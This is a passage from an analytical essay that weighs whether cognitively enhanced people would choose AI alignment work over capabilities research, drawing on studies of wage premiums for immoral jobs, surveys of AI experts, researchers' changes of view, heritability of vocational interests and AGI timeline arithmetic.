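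Both results slightly favour the optimistic view, but neither helps much in predicting whether someone would give up a large salary for other people's benefit.

### Work that people consider immoral

Someone who came to believe that capabilities research could kill everyone would presumably want more money to do it, or would refuse. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, studied how people respond to jobs with a bad moral reputation. In their model, the lowest wage that a worker will accept is:

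wage = u + c + θ × I

Here u is the value of what the worker gives up to take the job, c is the cost of the effort, I is how immoral the job seems, and θ is how much this worker minds doing immoral work. Suppose that u and c add up to $300,000 and I is 0.5. A researcher with a θ of $200,000 would want $400,000, while one with a θ of zero would accept $300,000. If enough researchers have a θ of zero to fill every vacancy, the employer doesn't have to pay the extra $100,000.

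Schneider and colleagues asked people in Switzerland to rate how immoral various industries were, then compared the ratings with official wage data. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7.4% to 14.8% more, depending on the industries included and who rated them. The researchers adjusted for workers' age, experience and several other characteristics, but tobacco and weapons companies might pay well for reasons unrelated to morality.

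They therefore also set up artificial labour markets in a laboratory, where jobs differed only in what they required people to do. The 240 participants in the first experiment began with a dice game in which they could earn more by lying, at some cost to another player and to a UNICEF fund for treating malaria. About a quarter lied to benefit themselves, and nearly all the others told the truth every time.

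Participants then competed for jobs advising a client. In one version of the market, the advice was honest and more or less harmless. In the other, the adviser had to recommend the worst of ten options and say that it would save the most children. If the client followed that advice, the malaria fund lost money. Nearly everyone wanted the honest job. Participants who had lied in the dice game applied for the dishonest job 91% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest. Those who didn't apply were turning the job down at any wage up to 50 francs, while the wage for the honest job settled at around 2.90. The dishonest job paid about 2.60 more on average, and the gap did not shrink as people watched others make money.

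### "Somebody else will do it"

A participant who refused the dishonest job might have prevented some harm, because the vacancy could go unfilled. AI researchers often say that their own refusal wouldn't prevent harm, since a company would hire the next candidate. Schneider and colleagues' second experiment is closer to that situation. Its 354 participants could take a job that involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths and moving money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Computer-controlled workers filled any vacancy that people refused, so refusing prevented nothing. Anyone who took the job could also pay a little of their own money to reduce the harm it did.

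Someone who cared only about results should have wanted the job in order to reduce the harm. But the more honest participants applied less often, 79% of the time compared with 97% for the liars. In the last five rounds, the job paid about 1.6 times as much as an equivalent one that moved money to the gun-safety charity. People seem to dislike doing this kind of work themselves, even when their refusal makes no difference.

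This helps fill one gap in the foresight argument. A capabilities researcher who became convinced of the danger might quit even if they expected a rival to build AGI anyway. It is less encouraging for safety teams at AI companies, because some conscientious people would probably avoid working at such a company even if they could make its products safer.

Participants who took the harmful job behaved better than expected. They paid to reduce the harm about 34% of the time, while people in the beneficial job paid to increase the benefit 17% of the time. Part of this difference may be because the harmful job paid more, so people in it could better afford to be generous. When Schneider and colleagues controlled for wages, the difference fell to about 10 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

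Alignment funders might hope for the opposite effect, with good people accepting lower pay to do good work, but the experiment found no sign of it. The beneficial job paid about the same as a neutral one, and the more honest participants were no keener on it than the less honest ones. However, moving small sums between charities for an hour is weak evidence about career choices, and many people do take pay cuts to work for charities.

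Whether this applies to capabilities research depends on whether people consider it immoral. The Swiss participants rated lists that included weapons and tobacco but not AI research. Many capabilities researchers, such as Barnett and his co-authors at Mechanize, think their work does good. For them, I is close to zero, so the size of θ is irrelevant.

OpenAI's salaries suggest that most of its recruits see it this way, or at least don't mind. If many good candidates thought capabilities research was immoral and alignment research was not, the company should have to pay more for capabilities researchers, and it doesn't seem to. (Candidates who object to one job at OpenAI may object to all of them.) If public opinion turned against the industry, the premium could grow. In the model, reputation matters as well as private belief, so even a researcher who thought the work was good might want extra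 pay if friends disapproved.

Schneider and colleagues measured honesty, not ability, so their results can't show whether a more able cohort would contain more people with a high θ. The results do suggest that if some members of a cohort came to see capabilities research as wrong, the companies would end up with the members who minded it least.

### What AI researchers believe

A direct test of the foresight argument would check whether more capable AI researchers worry more about AI risk. Surveys of researchers come closest to such a test, but so far they have mostly measured other things.

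*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on their views and their familiarity with AI safety ideas. The experts fell roughly into two camps, those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent people may be unable to control. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas.

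This supports the view that people who understand the danger worry about it, although worry could instead lead people to read about AI safety. The experts who hadn't heard of instrumental convergence were capable people who presumably could have understood it in a few minutes. If they only lacked knowledge, a good lecture might change their opinions as much as an extra 30 IQ points would.

Ability and knowledge are easy to confuse, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 60% of researchers who have read about AI safety are worried, compared with 20% of those who haven't, and that ability makes no further difference. Suppose also that half of the ablest researchers have read about it, but only a quarter of the others have:

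Ablest: 0.50 × 60% + 0.50 × 20% = 40%

Others: 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

A survey would find that the ablest researchers worried more, but that would not show that raising intelligence raises concern. If everyone in an enhanced cohort had read about AI safety at school, then on these assumptions 60% would be worried with or without the enhancement.

Experts' trust in AI companies also varies with where they work. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,013 American AI experts. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. People may trust whoever pays them (Sinclair's Razor), or those who distrust the companies may stay at universities. Company staff might also know more about what their employers do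 to prevent accidents.

Seniority could make researchers more or less likely to express concern about AI risk. Established researchers can say unpopular things with less danger to their careers, and some have enough money not to need a job. But many of them formed their views when AI could barely label photographs, whereas today's students have grown up with chatbots and warnings about them.

To isolate the effect of ability, a survey would have to compare researchers who differed in ability but had similar knowledge, seniority and employers. None of these surveys tested their respondents' ability. Citation counts would be easy to use instead, but they would be a poor measure because they grow with age and depend on the topic.

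Researchers who worry about AI risk don't necessarily change jobs. A larger survey from 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, at 5%. The survey is too old to show what researchers think now, but most of those who gave similar answers presumably kept doing AI research.

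### Well-known people who changed their minds

People who think that ability leads to concern about AI risk often mention Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent deep learning and are among the most cited scientists alive. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio began campaigning about them the same year. He has since moved from capabilities research to alignment, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer AI systems.

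Hinton and Bengio became more worried about AI in 2023, though their ability had not changed. Hinton said he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Bengio has written that he had met the arguments years earlier and not taken them seriously, partly because he wanted to feel good about his own research. If two of the most able people in the field needed to see ChatGPT before the danger seemed real, this is evidence against the idea that very able people can recognize the danger in advance. It also shows that people like them can change their minds when they see new evidence, which may be enough if the evidence arrives in time.

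Hinton is an equally good example for the pessimists. In 2015 he told the New Yorker that he expected governments to misuse AI. When asked why he continued his research, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Benson-Tilsen makes a very similar point about puzzles.

The pessimists can also point to the founders of AI companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and helped to found OpenAI later that year. Former OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety started Anthropic in 2021. All of these people saw the danger earlier than most, and they built the technology partly because they thought it would be safer in their hands. Their companies now employ many alignment researchers,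 but have also probably done more than any others to speed up capabilities.

In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Optimists can take it as a sign that people who work closely with AI come to worry about how fast it is moving. Pessimists can reply that the signatories were still working at AI companies, and that signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

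To calculate what share of employees signed the letter, we would need to know how many could have signed it. If the companies had 10,000 eligible employees, 11% signed, and if they had 50,000, about 2% did. Even the correct percentage would be hard to interpret, because some people who agreed with the letter may have been afraid to sign it, and others may never have seen it. Nobody knows whether the signatories were more able than their colleagues.

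The famous cases are worse in this respect, since people choose them for what they illustrate. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of AI wiping out humanity are absurd. Two of the three are worried, but even if they were a random sample of brilliant AI researchers, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 98% by the one-in-twenty test used for SMPY's survey. They aren't a random sample, because newspapers don't write about the thousands of very able researchers who have thought about the danger and quietly carried on or quietly left.

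## Whether enhanced people would resemble today's gifted

The members of SMPY's most able cohort were born gifted, grew up with few peers of similar ability and started work in the 1990s. Enhanced people would have unusual parents or be unusual volunteers, could be more able and far more numerous, and would mostly start work decades from now. Each of these differences could change how many of them chose alignment.

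### Parents who use embryo selection now

The closest thing to an enhanced cohort today is the small number of children whose parents chose among embryos by polygenic score. Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that the company Herasight screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ as well as disease. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that Herasight's competitor Nucleus Genomics offers predictions about intelligence and tests for about 2,000 hereditary diseases.

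Most of the parents are Silicon Valley executives, venture capitalists and entrepreneurs, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*, which draws on a Washington Post investigation. It reports that a full cycle costs $50,000 to $200,000 and that there were hundreds of these children worldwide by 2025. These details are rough because the account is second-hand and the market is private.

A child in such a family would probably hear a lot about AI companies and about the danger from AI, because many of the people who worry about it live nearby. If this doubled the share choosing alignment from 1% to 2% and the share choosing capabilities from 10% to 20%, more of the children would work on AI, but the ratio of alignment to capabilities researchers would stay at 0.1. Parents who own stock in AI companies might shift the ratio toward capabilities.

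Most people who use embryo screening seem to want a healthy child more than a brilliant one. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a 2024 review, describes a survey of only eight people who had used it, in which the most important motive was to transfer the healthiest embryo. In longer interviews with 26 American IVF patients, 24 were interested in screening, at least under some conditions, but only 7 in using it for traits. Parents who select for intelligence are therefore probably a minority of users, and these studies provide little evidence about what those parents hope their children will do.

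### How far children take after their parents

The parents' peculiarities matter only if they pass them on. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so doubling the difference between their correlations gives a rough estimate of heritability, the share of the variation between people that goes with genetic differences. Roeling, Willemsen and Boomsma (2016), in *Heritability of Working in a Creative Profession*, found a correlation of 0.68 for identical Dutch twins and 0.40 for fraternal ones:

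2 × (0.68 − 0.40) = 0.56

Their full statistical model also gave 56%. *Heritability of Interests* puts the figure for interests at about 50%, based on 924 pairs of twins raised together and 92 raised apart.

Yet children's interests resemble their parents' much less than these figures suggest. Betsworth, Bouchard and colleagues (1994), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Vocational Interests*, combined data on twins with data on adoptive and biological families. They attributed the variation in interests to four sources:

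- 12% to additive genetic effects, where each gene copy contributes separately
- 24% to non-additive effects, where the two copies of a gene act together
- 9% to the environment that family members share
- 55% to everything else, including measurement error.

Identical twins share the non-additive effects. A parent hands down only one copy of each gene, so a child can't inherit the pair. Parent and child share half of the additive effects and the family environment, which gives an expected correlation of:

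0.12 / 2 + 0.09 = 0.15

The observed median for broad types of interest was also 0.15, compared with 0.10 for adoptive parents and their children. *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* (Etzel, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2018) found correlations of 0.00 to 0.25 between 1,624 tenth graders and their parents.

Suppose both parents are two standard deviations above average in their interest in technology. With a correlation of 0.15 for each parent, their child would on average be at most 0.6 standard deviations above:

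2 × (2 × 0.15) = 0.6

If 10% of ordinary children are interested enough in technology to want a career in it, about 25% of these children would be, and the other three quarters would want to do something else. The true increase is probably smaller, because couples tend to share interests, so the second parent adds less than the first. But careers may run in families more strongly than interests do, since a parent in the industry can also offer contacts and advice.

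Values probably follow a similar pattern. Etzel and colleagues note that nearly all psychological characteristics are somewhat heritable, and that couples tend to resemble each other more in values than in personality. If altruism ran in families about as weakly as interests do, children of very altruistic parents would be only somewhat more altruistic than average, so choosing parents for their motives would be a poor way to produce alignment researchers.

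### Genes for IQ and choice of field

Selecting for intelligence could also change people's interests directly, if some of the same genetic variants affect both. *Genetic associations with educational fields* (Cheesman, Anapaz and colleagues, 2025) compared the DNA of 463,134 people in Finland, Norway and the Netherlands with what they had studied. Common variants explained about 7% of the variation in field on average. The paper gives much higher twin estimates for school subjects, about 50% for humanities and 60% for science and technology, partly because the DNA method misses rare variants and non-additive effects.

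The main pattern separated technical fields, such as engineering and natural science, from social ones, such as teaching and health care. Variants linked to technical fields also tended to go with higher IQ, with a genetic correlation of 0.37 for IQ in childhood and 0.19 in adulthood. If IQ and technical interest were equally heritable, a method that raised adult IQ by 30 points (two standard deviations) through these variants would shift people toward technical fields by:

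2 × 0.19 = 0.38 standard deviations

This would probably enlarge the supply of recruits for alignment and capabilities alike.

The variants linked to technical fields also went with lower agreeableness (−0.37), which could mean less altruism. Variants for high IQ wouldn't necessarily reduce agreeableness, because they may not be the same variants that link technical interests with being disagreeable. Cheesman and colleagues also warn that these associations could change if a field's pay, skills or gender norms changed.

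### Whether users would be transgressive

Benson-Tilsen raises a more worrying kind of selection. There are several reasons to be cautious about amplification, so the people who use it may tend to be those who ignore such reasons. He calls them "transgressive" and suggests that extremely smart people might be transgressive in some ways too. Transgressive people might do more harmful things, including AGI research, which would lower the share choosing alignment.

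For children, the worry depends on whether their parents are transgressive. In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, a survey of 1,427 Americans, 82% said they would be at least slightly interested in screening if they were already having IVF, and 30% would probably or definitely consider having IVF just to get it. Parents don't have to be very transgressive to do something that so many people would consider. But the questions were about screening in general, and parents who select for IQ may be more unusual. Their children would also have to take after them, and if the parent–child correlation were like the one for interests, the effect would be small.

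With adult methods, the people enhanced would be the same people who ignored the warnings. Somebody who volunteers for experimental surgery on a healthy brain presumably has an unusual attitude to risk. But some early volunteers might want the enhancement in order to work on alignment, since reducing the danger from AI is Benson-Tilsen's own main reason for promoting it. If half of the first 200 volunteers had this motive and acted on it, alignment would gain 100 researchers, a far higher share than one would expect from the career records. Selection among adults could make the share much higher or much lower.

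### Open access would probably come later

Selection would matter less if everyone who wanted enhancement could have it, as Benson-Tilsen assumes. He sees a strong moral case for sharing a working method, though he doesn't think its inventor must do so immediately. He expects that withholding it would cause justified conflict. He also thinks society has a strong interest in equal access because the same technology can reduce disease.

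He expects this only in the medium term for the methods that act before birth, after the expensive early stages. So the first enhanced children, who would also be the first to reach research age, would probably still come from unusual families. Prices would have to fall a lot to change that. Among people in *Public Attitudes* who were at least slightly interested in screening, the median person would pay no more than $1,000 for it, even if someone else covered the IVF.

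Wider access would weaken the link with Silicon Valley, which might help alignment. It could also hurt, because students from more educated families tend to choose financially riskier careers, according to research that Cheesman and colleagues cite. The child of a technology executive can afford to spend two years on an alignment grant that might not lead to a job. A child from a poorer family might prefer medicine, or a salary at an AI company. The overall effect on the share who choose alignment is therefore unclear, but it would be more favourable if alignment jobs were secure.

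### Abler than the samples, and more numerous

Someone who would have had an IQ of 156 without enhancement, and who gained 50 points from it, would be more able than almost anyone whose career psychologists have studied. Within the studied range, more able people did better in several careers but didn't move strongly toward any one of them, and nobody knows whether that pattern continues above that range.

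Benson-Tilsen thinks it is risky to know so little about the most able people. If enhanced people shared a strong tendency, it would greatly affect the world, and he suggests that most large changes are bad. That rule makes sense for something that works well, such as a healthy body. It is less persuasive about AI if, as he also argues, unaligned AGI is on course to arrive before anyone solves alignment, because there is then less for a change to make worse. Knowing little about the most able people should make any estimate of the share of enhanced researchers who would choose alignment less certain, but not lower.

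Numbers would change how these people grew up. A school with 1,000 pupils has, on average, 0.1 pupils in the top 1 in 10,000, so most such pupils have no equal in the building. If one pupil in ten had gained 50 IQ points, about 35 would be above the same cutoff:

100 × 0.35 = 35

With a gain of 30 points, there would be about four. As Benson-Tilsen hopes, having that many peers might lead fewer of them to choose solitary work on AGI. But friends also copy each other's careers. If an inspiring teacher or a popular classmate drew a school's most able pupils toward one field, dozens might follow. The share choosing alignment could therefore vary much more from one cohort to the next than if everyone chose independently.

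Some of the careers that today's gifted people follow would also have too few jobs for large numbers of enhanced people. At age 50, 10.8% of SMPY's top cohort had tenure at a research-intensive university. The same share of 100,000 enhanced people would be 10,800 tenured professors, and universities would be unlikely to create that many posts. Many who wanted to do research would have to look elsewhere. This would help alignment if the field had money to hire them, and otherwise would help AI companies.

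Current embryo selection is too weak for most of this to apply. A child who gains 5 points is still well within the ordinary range, and growing up in a rich family in the technology industry would probably affect that child's career more than the extra points.

### Careers that begin in the 2050s

A child born in 2030 would turn 22 in 2052 and might finish a doctorate around 2057. Today's salaries will probably predict that child's career choices no better than salaries in 2000 predicted who would work on AI in 2026.

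AI systems may by then do most capabilities research. In the earlier worked example, 20 recruits joined 600 people in alignment and 200 joined 10,000 in capabilities. Suppose AI systems also did the work of 90,000 capabilities researchers, while people still did all the alignment research:

Alignment: 20 / 600 ≈ 3.3%

Capabilities: 200 / 100,000 = 0.2%

If AI did nine tenths of capabilities research, the break-even ratio would fall from 0.06 to 0.006, and the share of enhanced people who chose capabilities would hardly matter. Companies would have less reason to pay people for that work, so more of the cohort might choose alignment. But if AI did nine tenths of alignment research as well, the 20 recruits would add only 0.3%, and they might be most useful checking the AI's work.

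If somebody had already solved alignment, hardly anyone would need to work on it, so it would do no harm if few enhanced researchers chose it. They would probably no longer have that choice if humans had already lost control of AI.

A long pause would eliminate most of the best-paid capabilities jobs, leaving speculative (Blue) research. A child who grew up under the ban might think of building AGI much as people now think of building biological weapons. Both effects favour alignment. But after 25 quiet years the danger might seem remote, and governments might stop paying for alignment research.

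Career choices in the 2050s can affect the outcome only if the alignment problem is still open by then. That is more likely if AI progress has been slow or a pause has held, and in those cases AI companies would probably have less money to offer recruits.

### Whether there is enough time

Benson-Tilsen agrees that methods that act before birth would be nearly useless if AGI came within 15 years, before the children grew up, but he doesn't think anyone should be confident that it will. He argues that AI systems get most of their skill from human examples, that they need far more of those examples than people do, and that help with coding doesn't speed up the most important research. He made this argument in early 2026, and it can be checked against each new generation of models.

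He also illustrates what different levels of risk would mean. If AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it still hasn't arrived 29 years from now, when a child born in 2030 turns 25, is:

0.95^29 ≈ 23%

At 10% a year, the chance is about 5%. Even then, Benson-Tilsen thinks it worth developing enhancement sooner. If it would save the world in 40 years instead of 50, the 5% rate gives a reduction in risk of:

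0.95^40 − 0.95^50 ≈ 5 percentage points

At 10% a year, the reduction is about 1 point. Both figures assume that enhanced people save the world. If the chance that enough of them would work on the problem and succeed were only one in five, the 5 points would shrink to 1.

A pause would improve these odds by reducing the yearly risk. If that risk were 2%, the chance that AGI hadn't arrived after 29 years would be about 56%. Benson-Tilsen compares a pause to bailing out a leaking boat, which helps only if somebody is also patching the hull, and he sees enhancement as one way to patch it.

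Strongly enhanced children would probably be born after 2030. Benson-Tilsen guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make a method for strong enhancement technically possible within 5 to 10 years. A child born in 2036 would turn 22 in 2058. One sceptic, in what they call a wild guess, expects strong enhancement to take about 50 years because a lightly modified generation would first have to reach adulthood in good health.

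Adult methods could be much faster, since nobody would have to grow up first. Someone enhanced in 2032 might choose between alignment and capabilities within a year or two, and today's pay data would describe that job market much better than the job market of the 2050s. That person would probably already have a career and would have to give something up to leave it. But Benson-Tilsen doubts that adult methods will arrive so soon. Each experiment could take months or years, and he expects the research to take decades without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Even a successful treatment might take years to show its full effect, as the person learned to think in new ways.
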